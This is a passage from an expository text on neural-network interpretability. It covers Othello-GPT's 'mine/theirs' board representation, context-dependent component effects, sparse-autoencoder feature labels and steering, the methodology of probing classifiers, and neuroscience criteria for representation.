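A useful repair adds only as much context as it needs and describes that context without mentioning the effect. An observer who defines c as "whatever makes s raise y" can fit any set of results and learns nothing about the next case. If ten independent yes-or-no circumstances all changed what s does, there would be 1,024 contexts to test. The observer also has to find the context in the network. In a transformer, an attention head can combine the states of two tokens, so s and its context may be at different tokens.

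Whether a repair meets these conditions depends on the network. In the best-known case, the context was only whose turn it was.

### Black or white, mine or theirs

Othello is a board game in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a grid of 64 squares. Each disc must trap a line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's colour. The trapped discs then change colour, so one move can change discs on the far side of the board.

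Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer to predict legal moves in Othello. The model, Othello-GPT, has eight layers and states of 512 numbers. It was trained on 20 million games of random legal moves, each written as a list of squares, and was given neither the board nor the rules. Its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% before training. Memorising games cannot explain this result, because a model trained without any games that began with one particular opening move, out of the four possible, still had an error rate of only 0.02% on the full test set.

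They then tested whether the model's states contained the position on the board. For each square, they trained a linear probe, which compares projections along a few directions, to classify the square as black, white or empty. These probes were wrong at least 20.4% of the time at every layer, not much better than the roughly 27% error of the same kind of probe on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, reduced the error to 1.7%.

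The information also affected the model's predictions. Li and colleagues adjusted the model's states until the nonlinear probe classified one square as holding a disc of the other colour. The model then mostly predicted moves that were legal on the altered board, even when no real game could have produced it. The model seemed to represent the board in a way no fixed direction could capture, which would have been a significant counterexample to the linear representation hypothesis.

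In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda came across a different explanation while looking at single neurons, some of which were active on every other move. One neuron in layer 5 seemed to respond to a white disc on square D1 and a black disc on E2 on odd-numbered moves, and to the same squares with the colours swapped on even-numbered moves. It therefore did not detect colours consistently. A linear probe that Nanda trained only on odd moves was almost perfect on them, and it worked reasonably well on even moves when he reversed its answers.

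Othello-GPT predicts moves for both players, and the rules treat the two colours alike. Whether a move is legal depends on which discs belong to the player about to move, whatever their colour, so the model's states record each disc as "mine" or "theirs" from that player's point of view.

The arithmetic is the same as reader B's. Let m be +1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The colour of the disc, with black as +1 and white as −1, is m × t. A linear probe can only add up weighted numbers, so it can't compute this product from m and t. A direction for "mine" indicates black discs on half of the moves and white discs on the other half, so the two cancel over a whole game. A nonlinear probe can compute the product, and Nanda suspects that this is how the original nonlinear probes succeeded.

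Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) tested the idea systematically on the same trained model in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*. Linear probes for black, white and empty were never more than 75% accurate. When the researchers changed the labels to mine, yours and empty, accuracy was 90.9% at the earliest stage they tested and reached 99.6% later. For comparison, always guessing the most common colour for each square at each point in the game is right 61.8% of the time.

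Nanda and colleagues also changed the model's representation of the board by adding a direction to its states. In 1,000 test positions, they pushed the state towards "mine" or "yours" on one square and compared the model's top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board. The predictions averaged 2.72 errors with no edit, 0.12 with the original method of editing with a nonlinear probe, and 0.10 with the added direction. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced the average from 2.73 to 0.02. So the "mine" and "yours" directions both encode the board and affect the model's predictions.

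Other studies found similar results. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that the player labels (mine and theirs) can be read linearly even from a single-layer Othello-GPT. *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), which re-examined several published probing results, reported that linear probes reached 74.5% accuracy with the colour labels and 98.6% with the player labels. A probe can guess much of the board without tracking which discs have changed colour, which accounts for some of that accuracy. The study estimated that the linear probe for the player labels recovers 92% of what such guessing misses.

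The inconsistency therefore came from the observers' labels. Both sets of labels describe the same trained weights, but the directions look consistent under only one of them. Nanda and colleagues call this the danger of "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a neuron in a physics model whose activation equals the square of the distance between two objects. An observer looking for distance would call this representation nonlinear, but Newton's law of gravity uses the squared distance, so the neuron already holds the quantity needed for that calculation.

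The new vocabulary doesn't explain everything the model does. From about the middle of a game onward, Nanda and colleagues could often read the correct legal moves from an earlier layer than the full board. They suggest that the model has simpler ways to find moves when few empty squares are left. Editing the model's representation of the board in late positions still changed the predictions as expected, with an average of 0.112 errors, compared with 1.988 without an edit.

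An observer's instruments can also make a network look inconsistent when it isn't. Some researchers read an intermediate state with a lens, which converts the state into the form the last layer would produce and then scores every token in the model's vocabulary. Many lenses learn this conversion from a collection of texts. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Readout Prism*, fitted one lens on English text and another on Chinese text and applied both to identical states of a model called Ministral-3-8B. At one layer, the two lenses gave different top tokens for every prompt, while two lenses fitted on the same language gave different top tokens at most 10% of the time. Yet at one layer, for up to 78% of prompts, the same underlying component contributed most to both lenses' top scores. Researchers who trusted different lenses could therefore form different firm beliefs about which language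 the model was "thinking" in, even though they had read the same state.

### Same facts, different task

A better vocabulary removes the inconsistency in Othello-GPT, but it would not remove the one in reader B's response to s. Finding out how often language models resemble reader B requires an experiment that changes the context but keeps the facts the same.

Mohapatra and Bassett (2026) did this in *Task Context Shapes Component Roles in Language Models*, using five models with 1.5 to 14 billion weights. Each prompt uses three invented names, here called A, B and C, and states whether each of the connections A → B, B → C and A → C is present. In one task, the model must say whether A → B and B → C are both present, which would make a path from A to C. In the other, it must say whether the direct connection A → C is present. With the same connections present, the two tasks can have opposite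 correct answers.

In each model, the researchers chose three attention heads at increasing depth, H1, H2 and H3, and one later point in the residual stream. They pushed one head's output up and down along a fixed direction and measured how much the state at a later point moved, which they call influence. They measured both the push and the response in standard deviations of normal variation.

Influence changed with the task in all five models. In Falcon-H1-1.5B, the smallest, H1's influence on H2 went from −0.0145 in the path task to +0.00101 in the direct-connection task, while H1's influence on H3 more than doubled, from 0.0107 to 0.0238. The positive value for H2 is so close to zero that the change could equally be described as a weak negative influence disappearing or as a change of sign like the one in the toy example. Mohapatra and Bassett mostly report changes in strength.

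They also measured importance, which is how much the output shifts away from the correct answer when a component's state is replaced by its average. In all four models where they compared the two measures, the pattern of influence changed more between tasks than the pattern of importance. This would be expected if components behaved like s, whose ablation does the same damage in both contexts. However, nearly all of the importance measure came from the later point in the residual stream. Among the three heads alone, influence changed more in two models and importance changed more in the other two.

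In two larger models, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-14B, the researchers changed which fact the models used by editing their internal states. They took the difference between the models' average early states under the instructions "read fact 1" and "read fact 2", and added it to the state while the written instruction still asked about fact 1. The models then answered about fact 2. The edit and its reverse switched the answer in all 512 prompts where the two facts called for different answers, and random edits switched none. After the edit, H2 and H3 responded mainly to fact 2. Restoring either head's earlier output undid less than 2% of the change in the answer, so neither head was responsible on its own.

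In this result, the heads respond to another fact, so the cause of their output has changed. That alone does not show inconsistent use. An experimenter would also have to make the same change to a head's output in two contexts and get different results.

Mohapatra and Bassett's prediction test comes closer to this. For each prompt, they pushed H2 along two directions that correspond to facts and recorded how H3 moved. If pushing H2 by a₁ moved H3 by b₁, and pushing it by a₂ moved H3 by b₂, their prediction for any other change x in H2 is

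predicted change in H3 = ½ [ b₁ (a₁ · x)/(a₁ · a₁) + b₂ (a₂ · x)/(a₂ · a₂) ]

Under this response map, the more x resembles a known push, the more H3 should move as it did after that push. The researchers made one map before the internal edit and another after it. They then changed H2 in a new way, by giving it the output it would have had if one fact were different, and tried to predict H3's response. As a baseline, they also made each prediction with the average of the two maps. In Gemma, switching from this average to the map for the current task cut the squared error by 53.6%, but in Qwen it cut the error by only 5.0%.

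An observer who ignored the task would use the average map, so these figures measure how much of the error comes from ignoring the task. For reader B, the two maps would be +1 and −1, their average would be zero, and using the right one would remove 100% of the error. By this measure, the link between H2 and H3 depends a great deal on context in Gemma and rather little in Qwen. Mohapatra and Bassett tested each map on the same prompt they built it from, so they do not yet know whether a map built from one set of prompts would work on others. They also note that each influence value depends on the direction and size of the push.

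A last experiment used versions of Gemma and Qwen with extra training on such problems. The models had to determine whether two connections were both present, so the first mattered only if the second was there. When the first connection mattered, the same change to H2 produced a squared response in H3 that was 1.40 times as large in Gemma, and 1.53 times as large in Qwen, as when it didn't. A label such as "the first connection is present" would be correct in both contexts, but an observer would need to know about the second connection to say how much effect the signal has.

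*Shared Relations, Specific Choices* (Shu, 2026) reports a clearer reversal of sign. It is a single-author preprint that covers only small models, the largest with about 1.5 billion weights. The prompts give facts such as "Lina is red" and "Niko is blue" and ask about one of the two people. Shu found a direction in the models' middle layers that varies with whether the two colours are the same or different, but changes little with which person the question is about. He then strengthened this signal by a fixed amount and measured how much the model then favoured the colour of the person in the question over the other person's.

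In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the same direction at the same dose had opposite effects in two prompt formats. The effect was +0.00304 when the answers were "orange" and "purple", and −0.00223 when they were "red" and "blue". Both confidence intervals exclude zero. In Llama-3.2-1B, the effect was positive in both formats, at +0.00395 and +0.00145.

Shu explains this with the local-effect formula. He considers eight conditions, one for each combination of the two colours and the person in question. If the gradient of the output along the direction were the same in all eight, a small shift couldn't change the preference. The effect comes entirely from differences between conditions, and the prompt format can change which differences are larger. But the effects are only thousandths of a point in the model's scores. The two formats also differ in their wording and their answer words, so the experiment can't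 show which of these reversed the effect. The experiment is good evidence that a fixed direction's effect can change sign within one model, but it is weak evidence about how often this matters.

### What triggers a feature and what the feature does

Researchers now label large numbers of directions, mostly by machine. They often get the directions from a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions chosen from a very long list. Each direction on the list is called a feature. In one well-known study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, the longest list had about 34 million features, far too many for people to inspect.

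Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026), in *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, describe how the labels are made. A program collects texts on which a feature is strongly active and gives them to a language model, which writes a short description to serve as the label. The language model then uses the label to predict where else the feature will be active, and the label's score is the accuracy of these predictions. The procedure does not test how the feature affects the output. For the signal s, it would produce a label like "true statements", which would score perfectly but leave the effect on reader B unknown.

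*Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) compared labels of this kind with labels based on a feature's effects. In one method, the researchers amplified a feature and described it by the tokens whose probabilities changed most. Labels based on the triggering texts were usually better at predicting when a feature would be active but generally worse at predicting its effect on the model's output. Sometimes the two descriptions together suggested a meaning that neither gave alone.

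A feature can do the same job every time even when its trigger and effect have different labels. Smoke triggers a fire alarm, for example, and the alarm's job is always to get people out of the building. To tell whether a feature is used consistently, like the alarm, or inconsistently, like s, a researcher has to measure its effect in many contexts.

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) provides two scores for this. The researchers add a feature's direction to the state in a range of contexts and record the changes in the output. The first score is high only if the changes point the same way. The second is high if they lie along one line, whatever their sign. The effects of s on reader B, +2 and −2, should score low on the first and high on the second. From that combination, a researcher could infer that the signal has an orderly effect and that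 some unknown context is reversing it.

*Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026) recommends trying a range of steering strengths, because a feature's effect may change direction partway through that range while the text stays coherent. Testing a single strength can't reveal this. The paper also recommends steering several features together, since other features can compensate when only one changes.

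Ronge and colleagues found similar problems when they tried to reproduce Anthropic's published results on Llama 3.1, an open model. In Anthropic's demonstration, researchers strengthened a feature labelled "transit infrastructure" and asked the model for the best way to get to a nearby grocery store. The answer changed from "Walk" to "Walk across the bridge", as the label would suggest. Ronge and colleagues could reproduce basic steering of this kind, but its success depended on the layer, the strength and the context. It is hard to say how much of this variation arises because the network uses the same feature inconsistently. Steering may also fail because the autoencoder picked out a poor direction, or because a direction that is good for detecting something is not always good for changing it.

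### Signals with a steady effect

Many signals do keep the same effect from case to case, including one in Shu's own results. He removed the same-or-different signal from prompts about new names and replaced it with a direction he had estimated from other names. In all three of his models, this brought the output closer to its original value than either a random direction or the same direction with its sign reversed. So within one prompt format, the sign was stable enough to carry over to new names.

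*Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026) examines language models that sometimes write a minus where the answer needs a plus when working out determinants or integrating by parts. The researchers found a direction associated with the minus sign and removed it from the states at the point where the model writes the sign. At the strongest setting, this turned 42 of 121 wrong minuses into pluses in Llama's determinants, and 62 of 185 in Mistral's.

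The direction pushed towards a minus whether or not a minus was correct. When the researchers also removed it from problems where the minus was right, Llama changed 131 of 138 correct minuses to pluses in determinants and all 24 in integration by parts. An observer who tested only the wrong minuses might label the direction "sign error" and hope to use it to correct the model, but "minus" is the better label because it describes the direction's effect in both kinds of case. A fifth model, Phi, barely responded, changing only 6 of 173 wrong minuses in determinants and 4 of 108 in integration by parts, so a label that works in one model has to be tested again in the next.

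## What does a probe measure?

Linear probes on Othello-GPT did far better when researchers changed the labels from colours to players, although the model's states were the same. A probe's score therefore depends on the observer's choices as well as the network, and some choices can produce a high score that has little to do with what the network has learned.

### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a language model's states distinguish parts of speech. She collects sentences in which linguists have tagged every word as a noun, verb, adjective and so on. She runs the model on them and records its state for each word at one layer. Then she trains a small classifier to predict the tags from the recorded states, leaving the model's own weights unchanged. She measures how often the classifier is right on sentences it wasn't trained on.

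The simplest classifier is a linear probe, which multiplies the state h by a table of weights W to get one score for each possible tag:

p = softmax(Wh + b)

Here b is a list of constants, one per tag, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to one. Each row of W is one of the directions along which the probe measures the state. Training adjusts W and b to minimise the cross-entropy loss,

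loss = −(1/n) × Σ log₂ p(yᵢ | hᵢ)

where n is the number of words and p(yᵢ | hᵢ) is the probability that the probe gives to the correct tag of word i. A word adds 0.15 bits to the sum if that probability is 90%, and one bit if it is 50%. For a linear probe, training can't get stuck in a solution that is only locally the best.

*Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) applied this method to image classifiers and compared the probes to thermometers placed at many points in the network. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into a thousand categories, a probe on the input was wrong 99% of the time. The error fell at almost every block of layers, reaching 31% at the last. Training directly pushed only the final layer to make the categories easy to separate, so the steady improvement across the blocks was a by-product.

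Researchers had already trained similar classifiers on fixed lists of numbers that represent words, as Belinkov (2021) recounts in *Probing Classifiers*, a review of the method. Belinkov asks how to interpret a probe's score of, say, 87.8%. Always guessing the most common label might score higher, so researchers compare the probe with that baseline, with a probe on simpler states, or with a probe on an untrained copy of the network. For an upper limit, they use human performance or a separate model trained end to end on the task.

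A probe's accuracy estimates how often it will be right about new inputs of the same kind. Its average loss on new inputs can be used to estimate how much information the state carries about what the probe predicts. For example, if a word has one of two equally common tags, the uncertainty about its tag is one bit, so a probe with an average loss of 0.3 bits shows that the state carries at least 0.7 bits about the tag. A better probe might extract more.

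### Why "the information is there" says little

A network calculates its states from the input alone, so a state can't hold more information about a property than the input does. For a property Y, an input X and a state h, information theory gives

I(Y; h) ≤ I(Y; X)

and each further layer can only keep this information or lose some of it. Yet probes in ResNet-50 did better the deeper they went. Alain and Bengio explain this with a photograph of a lion, shown once as a picture and once as a page of computer code. The code contains at least as much information, but only the picture lets a person notice the lion in time to run away.

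*Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) gives a more extreme example. If someone numbered every possible sentence, a sentence's number would carry as much information about its grammar as BERT's state for that sentence, although nobody could use that information. So we learn almost nothing from finding that a layer contains information about parts of speech, because the raw text contains it too.

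Pimentel and colleagues, who raised this problem in 2020, argued that the most complex probe gives the best estimate of the information in a state. Hewitt and colleagues replied that probing should instead measure how easily a property can be extracted, because the layers of a network do useful work by making some properties easier to extract.

For this they use a theory of *usable information* by Xu and colleagues (2020). The observer first chooses a family V of permitted probes, such as all linear ones. The uncertainty about Y for someone who has a state R, written H_V(Y|R), is the lowest average loss that any probe in V can reach. Usable information is the reduction in uncertainty that the state brings:

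I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|R)

If V contains every possible function, this equals ordinary mutual information.

The small network with signals s and c shows the difference. Let Y be whether s and c agree. The pair (s, c) determines Y completely, so it carries one bit about Y. But no weighted sum of s and c separates the cases where they agree from those where they differ, so a linear probe can do no better than give each answer a probability of 50%, and the usable information is zero. Reader B's output y adds no information about Y in the ordinary sense, but a linear probe can read Y from it, so the usable information rises to one bit.

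Anyone making a claim about usable information must therefore specify which probes the observer allowed. Linear probes can be justified for a transformer because its heads and neurons begin by multiplying the state by weights. But they then apply nonlinear steps, so a linear probe may miss information that a later layer can use.

### What a layer adds

Many words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a probe can get most tags right if it can identify the word. To measure what a layer contributes beyond that, researchers often subtract the score of a probe given only the word.

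Subtracting the accuracy of a probe that has only the word can hide the information researchers are looking for. Suppose 90% of the words in a text have a fixed tag, half of them noun and half verb, and the other 10% are nouns half of the time and verbs the other half. A probe that has only the word is right 95% of the time. If a layer records the correct tag for the ambiguous words and nothing for the rest, a probe on that layer gets all of the ambiguous words and half of the others right, for an accuracy of 55%. The difference is −40 points, so the layer looks useless even though it records the correct tag for every ambiguous word.

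Hewitt and colleagues avoid this with conditional probing. They train one probe on the word and the layer's state together and another on the word alone, then subtract:

score(word and state) − score(word alone)

In the example, the difference is 100% − 95%, or 5 percentage points, which is the layer's actual contribution. When the score is the loss, the difference estimates how much usable information the state adds to what the word already provides.

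### Probes that learn the task themselves

A powerful probe trained on many labelled examples may learn to tag words itself, using the state only to identify each word. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, devised a way to detect this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "dog" might be tagged as a preposition wherever it appeared. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict these tags, which they call a control task. Since the tags have nothing to do with grammar, the probe can succeed only by memorising which word has which tag. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task.

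They tested probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model with one layer of fixed word representations and two layers that also use the rest of the sentence. The network probes in the table have one hidden layer.

| Probe on ELMo's first sentence layer | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network, 1,000 neurons | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Small network, 10 neurons | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

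The probes are about equally accurate on real tags, but the network with 1,000 neurons does almost as well on random tags, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence that ELMo has organised words by part of speech. This probe also tended to tag "Systems" in "Environmental Systems Co." as a plural name. Hewitt and Liang suspect that it combined a sign that the word was plural with a sign that it was a name, which ELMo itself may not do. Cutting the hidden layer to ten neurons removed much of the probe's capacity to memorise and barely reduced its accuracy on real tags. Dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, is the most popular way to restrain a probe, but it did not reliably help.

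Selectivity also changed the comparison between layers. The linear probe was slightly less accurate on ELMo's second sentence layer, at 96.6%, but its selectivity there was higher, at 31.4. Hewitt and Liang suggested that the probe was more accurate on the first layer because that layer made individual words easier to identify. Conditional probing later supported part of this explanation. With the ordinary subtraction, the first layer provided 0.20 bits about part of speech beyond the fixed word representations, and the second provided 0.16. Conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20, halving the gap.

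A probe may score well on random tags partly because of the states it reads, since a state that clearly identifies its word makes that word's tag easier to memorise. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that obtains labels by prompting the model instead of training a separate classifier on its states. The probe reached 74.48% on random tags, only 19.80 points below its score on real ones. That gap, Hewitt and Liang's measure of selectivity, was the smallest in the comparison, but the paper's other tests had suggested the opposite. The paper therefore questions whether success on random tags is due to the probe alone.

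### Counting the effort

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, measure how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. They imagine that Alice has a set of states and their tags, that Bob has only the states, and that Alice wants to send him the tags in as few bits as possible. She sends the first 0.1% without any compression. Both of them then train the same probe on those tags, and Alice uses its predictions to compress the next batch. A tag costs few bits if the probe gave it a high probability. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue with larger and larger batches. With K possible tags and t₁ words in the first batch, the total length in bits is

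L = t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(tag | state)

where the sum covers every later word and p comes from the latest probe at the time. If the states have a simple relation to the tags, the probe learns it from a few examples and the message is short. If the probe has to memorise the tags word by word, the message is long, even if the final probe is very accurate.

The difference was clearest at ELMo's fixed word layer. The probe there was more accurate on random tags (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), which would make its selectivity negative, but the random tags took 302,000 bits to send and the real ones 173,000. At the first sentence layer, the random tags took 515,000 bits and the real ones 96,000. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs. At the word layer, eight of them were more accurate on the random tags, but the real tags had a shorter description length in all ten.

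In a second version of the method, Alice also sends the probe's weights, so training removes any neuron that takes more bits to send than it saves. At the first sentence layer, the probe for real tags kept 55 of the 1,000 neurons in its first hidden layer and 35 of the 1,000 in its second, while the probe for random tags kept 272 and 260.

### Networks that have learned nothing

Probes often work well even on a network with random weights, and their success then can't be evidence of what the network learned in training. Alain and Bengio put probes in an untrained classifier of handwritten digits and found that the error fell from 8% at the input to 2% after a few random layers. Most of the improvement came from the first relu. Random layers mix the input without destroying its information, and the relu gives a linear probe nonlinear combinations of the input to use.

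Hewitt and Liang saw the same in language. They passed ELMo's fixed word representations through untrained layers, and a linear probe still identified the part of speech of 96.3% of words, compared with 97.2% for ELMo's first trained layer and 96.6% for its second. Selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained layers and 31.4 for the second trained layer, so probes on the untrained layers relied more on identifying individual words. Accuracy alone might suggest that the second trained layer had learned almost nothing about parts of speech.

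Voita and Titov made a similar comparison on a set of tests called edge probing, in which a probe receives the states for one or two stretches of a sentence and predicts a label, such as the type of phrase or the grammatical relation between the two stretches. For part of speech, the trained layer scored 97.8% and the random one 95.7%, but the tags took 192,000 bits to send with the trained states and 294,000 with the random ones. For phrase types, accuracy was 86.4% against 77.6%, and the description lengths were 570,000 and 1,081,000 bits. Description length thus separates learned structure from what the word representations and a random mixture of their neighbours already provide.

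### Answers that the probe has met before

The tests may be too easy. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, examined 17 of the datasets behind such results. They looked for test items that also occur in the training data and have only one label there. For example, if "Google" is always labelled "organisation" in training, a probe can label it correctly in the test without using the rest of the sentence. Such items made up 98% of the test items in one part-of-speech dataset, but only about 3% in a dataset on relations between nouns.

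Ray Choudhury and Kalra then removed these items and tested probes on trained and random versions of BERT and RoBERTa. On a task that divides sentences into phrases, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 12% of its original value on trained BERT and by 25% on random BERT. Accuracy fell more with the random versions in 11 of the 17 datasets. In most of the others, there was little to remove or the difference between the two versions was negligible.

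On this evidence, much of the surprising success of random networks came from repetition in the data. Ray Choudhury and Kalra conclude that description length is not strictly necessary, because ordinary linear probes separate trained from random networks once the repeated items are removed. Both remedies address memorising, since a long description is often a sign of it and cleaned data leave less to memorise. But researchers can clean the data only if they know which shortcut to look for.

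### Reading the neighbours

In "The Met is closing soon", a person can tell that "Met" is a noun from "the" before it and "is" after it. If a probe can predict the part of speech from the model's state for "Met" alone, the model might have already worked it out. But the state might only record the neighbouring words, with the probe inferring the part of speech from them, as Kunz and Kuhlmann (2020) point out in *Classifier Probes May Just Learn from Linear Context Features*.

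One study tested whether a word's state contains a record of its neighbours by training probes to name them from that state, choosing from 8,282 words. The probes named the next word correctly 62.3% of the time at layer 3 of BERT, and the previous word 51.2% of the time at layer 2. For words three places away, accuracy reached 14.7%, compared with about 6% at the model's first layer, where the states don't yet depend on the sentence.

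This gives a rival explanation for many results on grammar, that the probe uses only the identities of nearby words. Kunz and Kuhlmann call this the context-only hypothesis. Control tasks can't rule it out, because each random tag depends only on the word itself, not its neighbours. Untrained networks are a better comparison, since their states also mix in information about neighbouring words. But a trained network may do better than an untrained one just because it preserves that information more cleanly. Kunz and Kuhlmann found no baseline that settles whether the hypothesis is correct, and recommend saying only that the states contain features that help a probe learn the task.

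Conditional probing suggests a partial test, which is to add the neighbouring words to the baseline and see whether the state still improves the score. With linear probes, an improvement would show that the probe can get something from the state that it can't get from a weighted sum over those words. It wouldn't prove that the model represents grammar as linguists describe it, because the improvement could come from another combination of words, or from words further away. The grammar of a sentence depends on its words, so the dispute is about how much of the grammar the model has already worked out before the probe is applied.

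Position can be a confound too. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which states from a model's written reasoning will recover the right answer when researchers insert them into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only how early a state is. As a control, the researchers shuffled the labels among states at the same position and retrained the probes, which keeps the link between labels and position but breaks any other. They scored each probe by the chance that it ranks a random successful state above a random failed one. The real probes outscored the control probes in all 50 cases, by an average of 0.284 for a Llama model and 0.263 for a Qwen model, so the real probes detected something besides position.

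### When a probe fails

Early studies often took a low probe score as a sign that the network doesn't represent a property. Belinkov quotes one from 2018 that takes low accuracy to suggest that the hidden state does not represent the information. Another, from 2017, allows that the information may be there in a form that isn't useful. Barez and colleagues list inferring absence from a low score among the inappropriate uses of probing.

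A low score shows only that one kind of probe, trained on a certain amount of data, did not extract the property from one place in the network. Linear probes failed on the pair (s, c) and on the disc colours in Othello-GPT, although the information was present in both cases. A property may also be easy to extract at some layers but not at others, as with the neighbouring words in BERT.

Restricting the probe makes it more likely to miss information that is there. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to find the word on which each word depends grammatically. A probe that is linear in each of the two words' states was right 89.0% of the time, and a network with two hidden layers was right 93.9% of the time. The larger probe also scored 92.0% on the control task, so memorising may account for some of its lead, but Hewitt and Liang conclude that the simpler probe can't extract some of the information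 about grammar. Kunz and Kuhlmann found that their most restricted probes often did no better on BERT's and ELMo's states than on representations that ignore the sentence. A more powerful probe is less likely to miss information, but it may compute something that the network hasn't.

A researcher can narrow the possible reasons for a probe's failure by trying more kinds of probe. *Refit the Probe* (2026), which trains small models on artificial tasks, reports that a linear probe scored only 0.560 on one property at one layer, and that a probe with a hidden layer scored 0.525. The second score makes it less likely that the linear probe failed merely because it was linear. Showing that the information is absent would require ruling out every possible probe, which no finite set of experiments can do.

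### Current practice

By 2026, probing had well-known safeguards. Barez and colleagues ask researchers to report control-task scores, use the simplest adequate probe, show the trend across layers as well as the best result, and repeat the experiment with different random seeds and data splits. They see probing mainly as a quick way to find candidates for further study. They require an intervention to establish whether the network uses a property that a probe can decode.

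Researchers also fit their controls to the task. Hewitt and Liang's random tags suit properties of single words, and Belinkov notes that it is less clear how to extend them to whole sentences. A similar problem arises in *Refit the Probe*, which studies sequences whose correct label changes from step to step. One of its tasks is parity, where a model tracks whether a count is odd or even. As a control, the paper gave each sequence the complete series of labels from another sequence, and did this ten times for each of three trained models. The control probes averaged between 49.8% and 50.2% accuracy, about the same as guessing, while the real probes were right at least 99.97% of the time.

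*What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apple researchers, applies the method to three recent models that handle both images and text. The researchers showed the models pictures of simple objects and asked whether a certain object was present. They trained linear probes on the residual stream to predict other facts about the picture. Each picture appeared in several questions, so they kept all the questions about one picture in the same part of the data. Otherwise a probe could have memorised a picture in training and recognised it in the test.

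The probes decoded nearly every property almost perfectly, including the colours and number of background objects that no question mentioned. The exception was the position of the object the question asked about. Fedzechkina and colleagues then trained probes on the models' final scores for possible answers. Probes given only the scores for "yes" and "no" could decode little except what affected the answer, such as whether the picture was blurred. With the scores of other likely tokens as well, they could often identify the object's material and size, even though the model only had to answer yes or no.

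## Does the network use what an observer can decode?

The Apple researchers' probes could identify the colours of background objects from a model's states, although no question mentioned those objects. The colours may have played no part in the model's answers. Neuroscientists ran into this problem first, because they were training classifiers on brain recordings long before anyone trained a probe on a language model.

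### Two receivers

In a typical brain-decoding experiment, volunteers look at pictures of faces and houses while a scanner records changes in blood oxygen in thousands of small cubes of brain tissue. A classifier then learns to predict from the recordings which kind of picture a volunteer was looking at. Some philosophers criticise the inference that, if the classifier succeeds, the recorded activity represents faces and houses. They call this inference the decoder's dictum.

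De-Wit, Alexander and colleagues (2016) object in *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?* that such experiments usually treat the experimenter as the receiver of the information. Information theory began as a theory of communication, in which a signal matters because a receiver can tell one message from another. They argue that the relevant receiver for brain activity is the rest of the cortex. The Psychonomic Society's *Opening the black box within the black box* quotes their hope that researchers will look for "differences that could be decoded by the rest of the brain".

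The experimenter has a list of the pictures shown, a computer, and measurements from many places at once, while a patch of cortex has only the signals that arrive along its own connections. A probe has similar advantages over an attention head, because the observer trains the probe with correct labels and gives it the whole state, while the head gets only what its weights extract.

Romain Brette criticized the idea of neural coding more broadly in *Is coding a relevant metaphor for the brain?* (2019). Neuroscientists often say that a neuron "encodes" the tilt of a line if its firing rate changes with the tilt. But the rate may also change with the line's contrast, so a faint vertical line and a bright tilted one could produce the same rate. An experimenter who holds the contrast fixed can decode the tilt, but only by using information about the experiment that isn't in the firing rate. Brette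 also argues that a neuron's spikes are events that act on other neurons at particular moments, in loops that run through the body and the world. He thinks that treating spikes as a code for later parts of the brain to read gets this causal structure wrong.

One of the short replies published with Brette's article defends information theory but criticizes the assumptions that researchers combine with it. It argues that researchers pay too little attention to the receiver, decode parts of the brain in isolation, and assume that the goal of perception is an accurate copy of the world. The reply seems right about artificial networks at least, because an observer can look up the receiver's weights and examine what information gets through them.

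### Four criteria

Pohl, Walker and colleagues (2024), in *Desiderata of evidence for representation in neuroscience*, set out what neuroscientists try to show when they claim that a neural response represents something. (Ned Block, whose theory of conceptual role came up earlier, is one of the authors.) The response should be sensitive to the feature, specific to it, invariant to other features, and functional. Sensitivity and specificity have simple formulas. For a feature s and a response r,

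sensitivity = I(s; r) / H(s)

specificity = I(s; r) / H(r)

Pohl and colleagues use the ripeness of an apple as their example. Suppose half of the apples are ripe and a response has four equally common levels. Two of the levels occur only with ripe apples, and the other two only with unripe ones. The uncertainty about ripeness is one bit, the uncertainty about the response is two bits, and ripeness and the response share one bit of information. Sensitivity is 1, because anyone who knows the response can tell whether the apple is ripe. Specificity is 0.5, because one of the response's two bits is unrelated to ripeness.

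A researcher has to vary other features to check invariance. If every ripe apple in the experiment is red and every unripe one is green, the researcher can't tell a response to colour from a response to ripeness without adding a variety that is green when ripe.

A response is functional if it makes its information available to later processes, for instance by affecting whether the person eats the apple. This is the only criterion about what the response causes. Researchers usually estimate sensitivity with decoders and specificity with models that predict the response from the stimulus. A high probe score is evidence of sensitivity, but it doesn't show whether the response meets the other three criteria. Pohl and colleagues restrict their main account to responses that carry information about the state of the world, which excludes representations of goals.

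### Activity that cancels out

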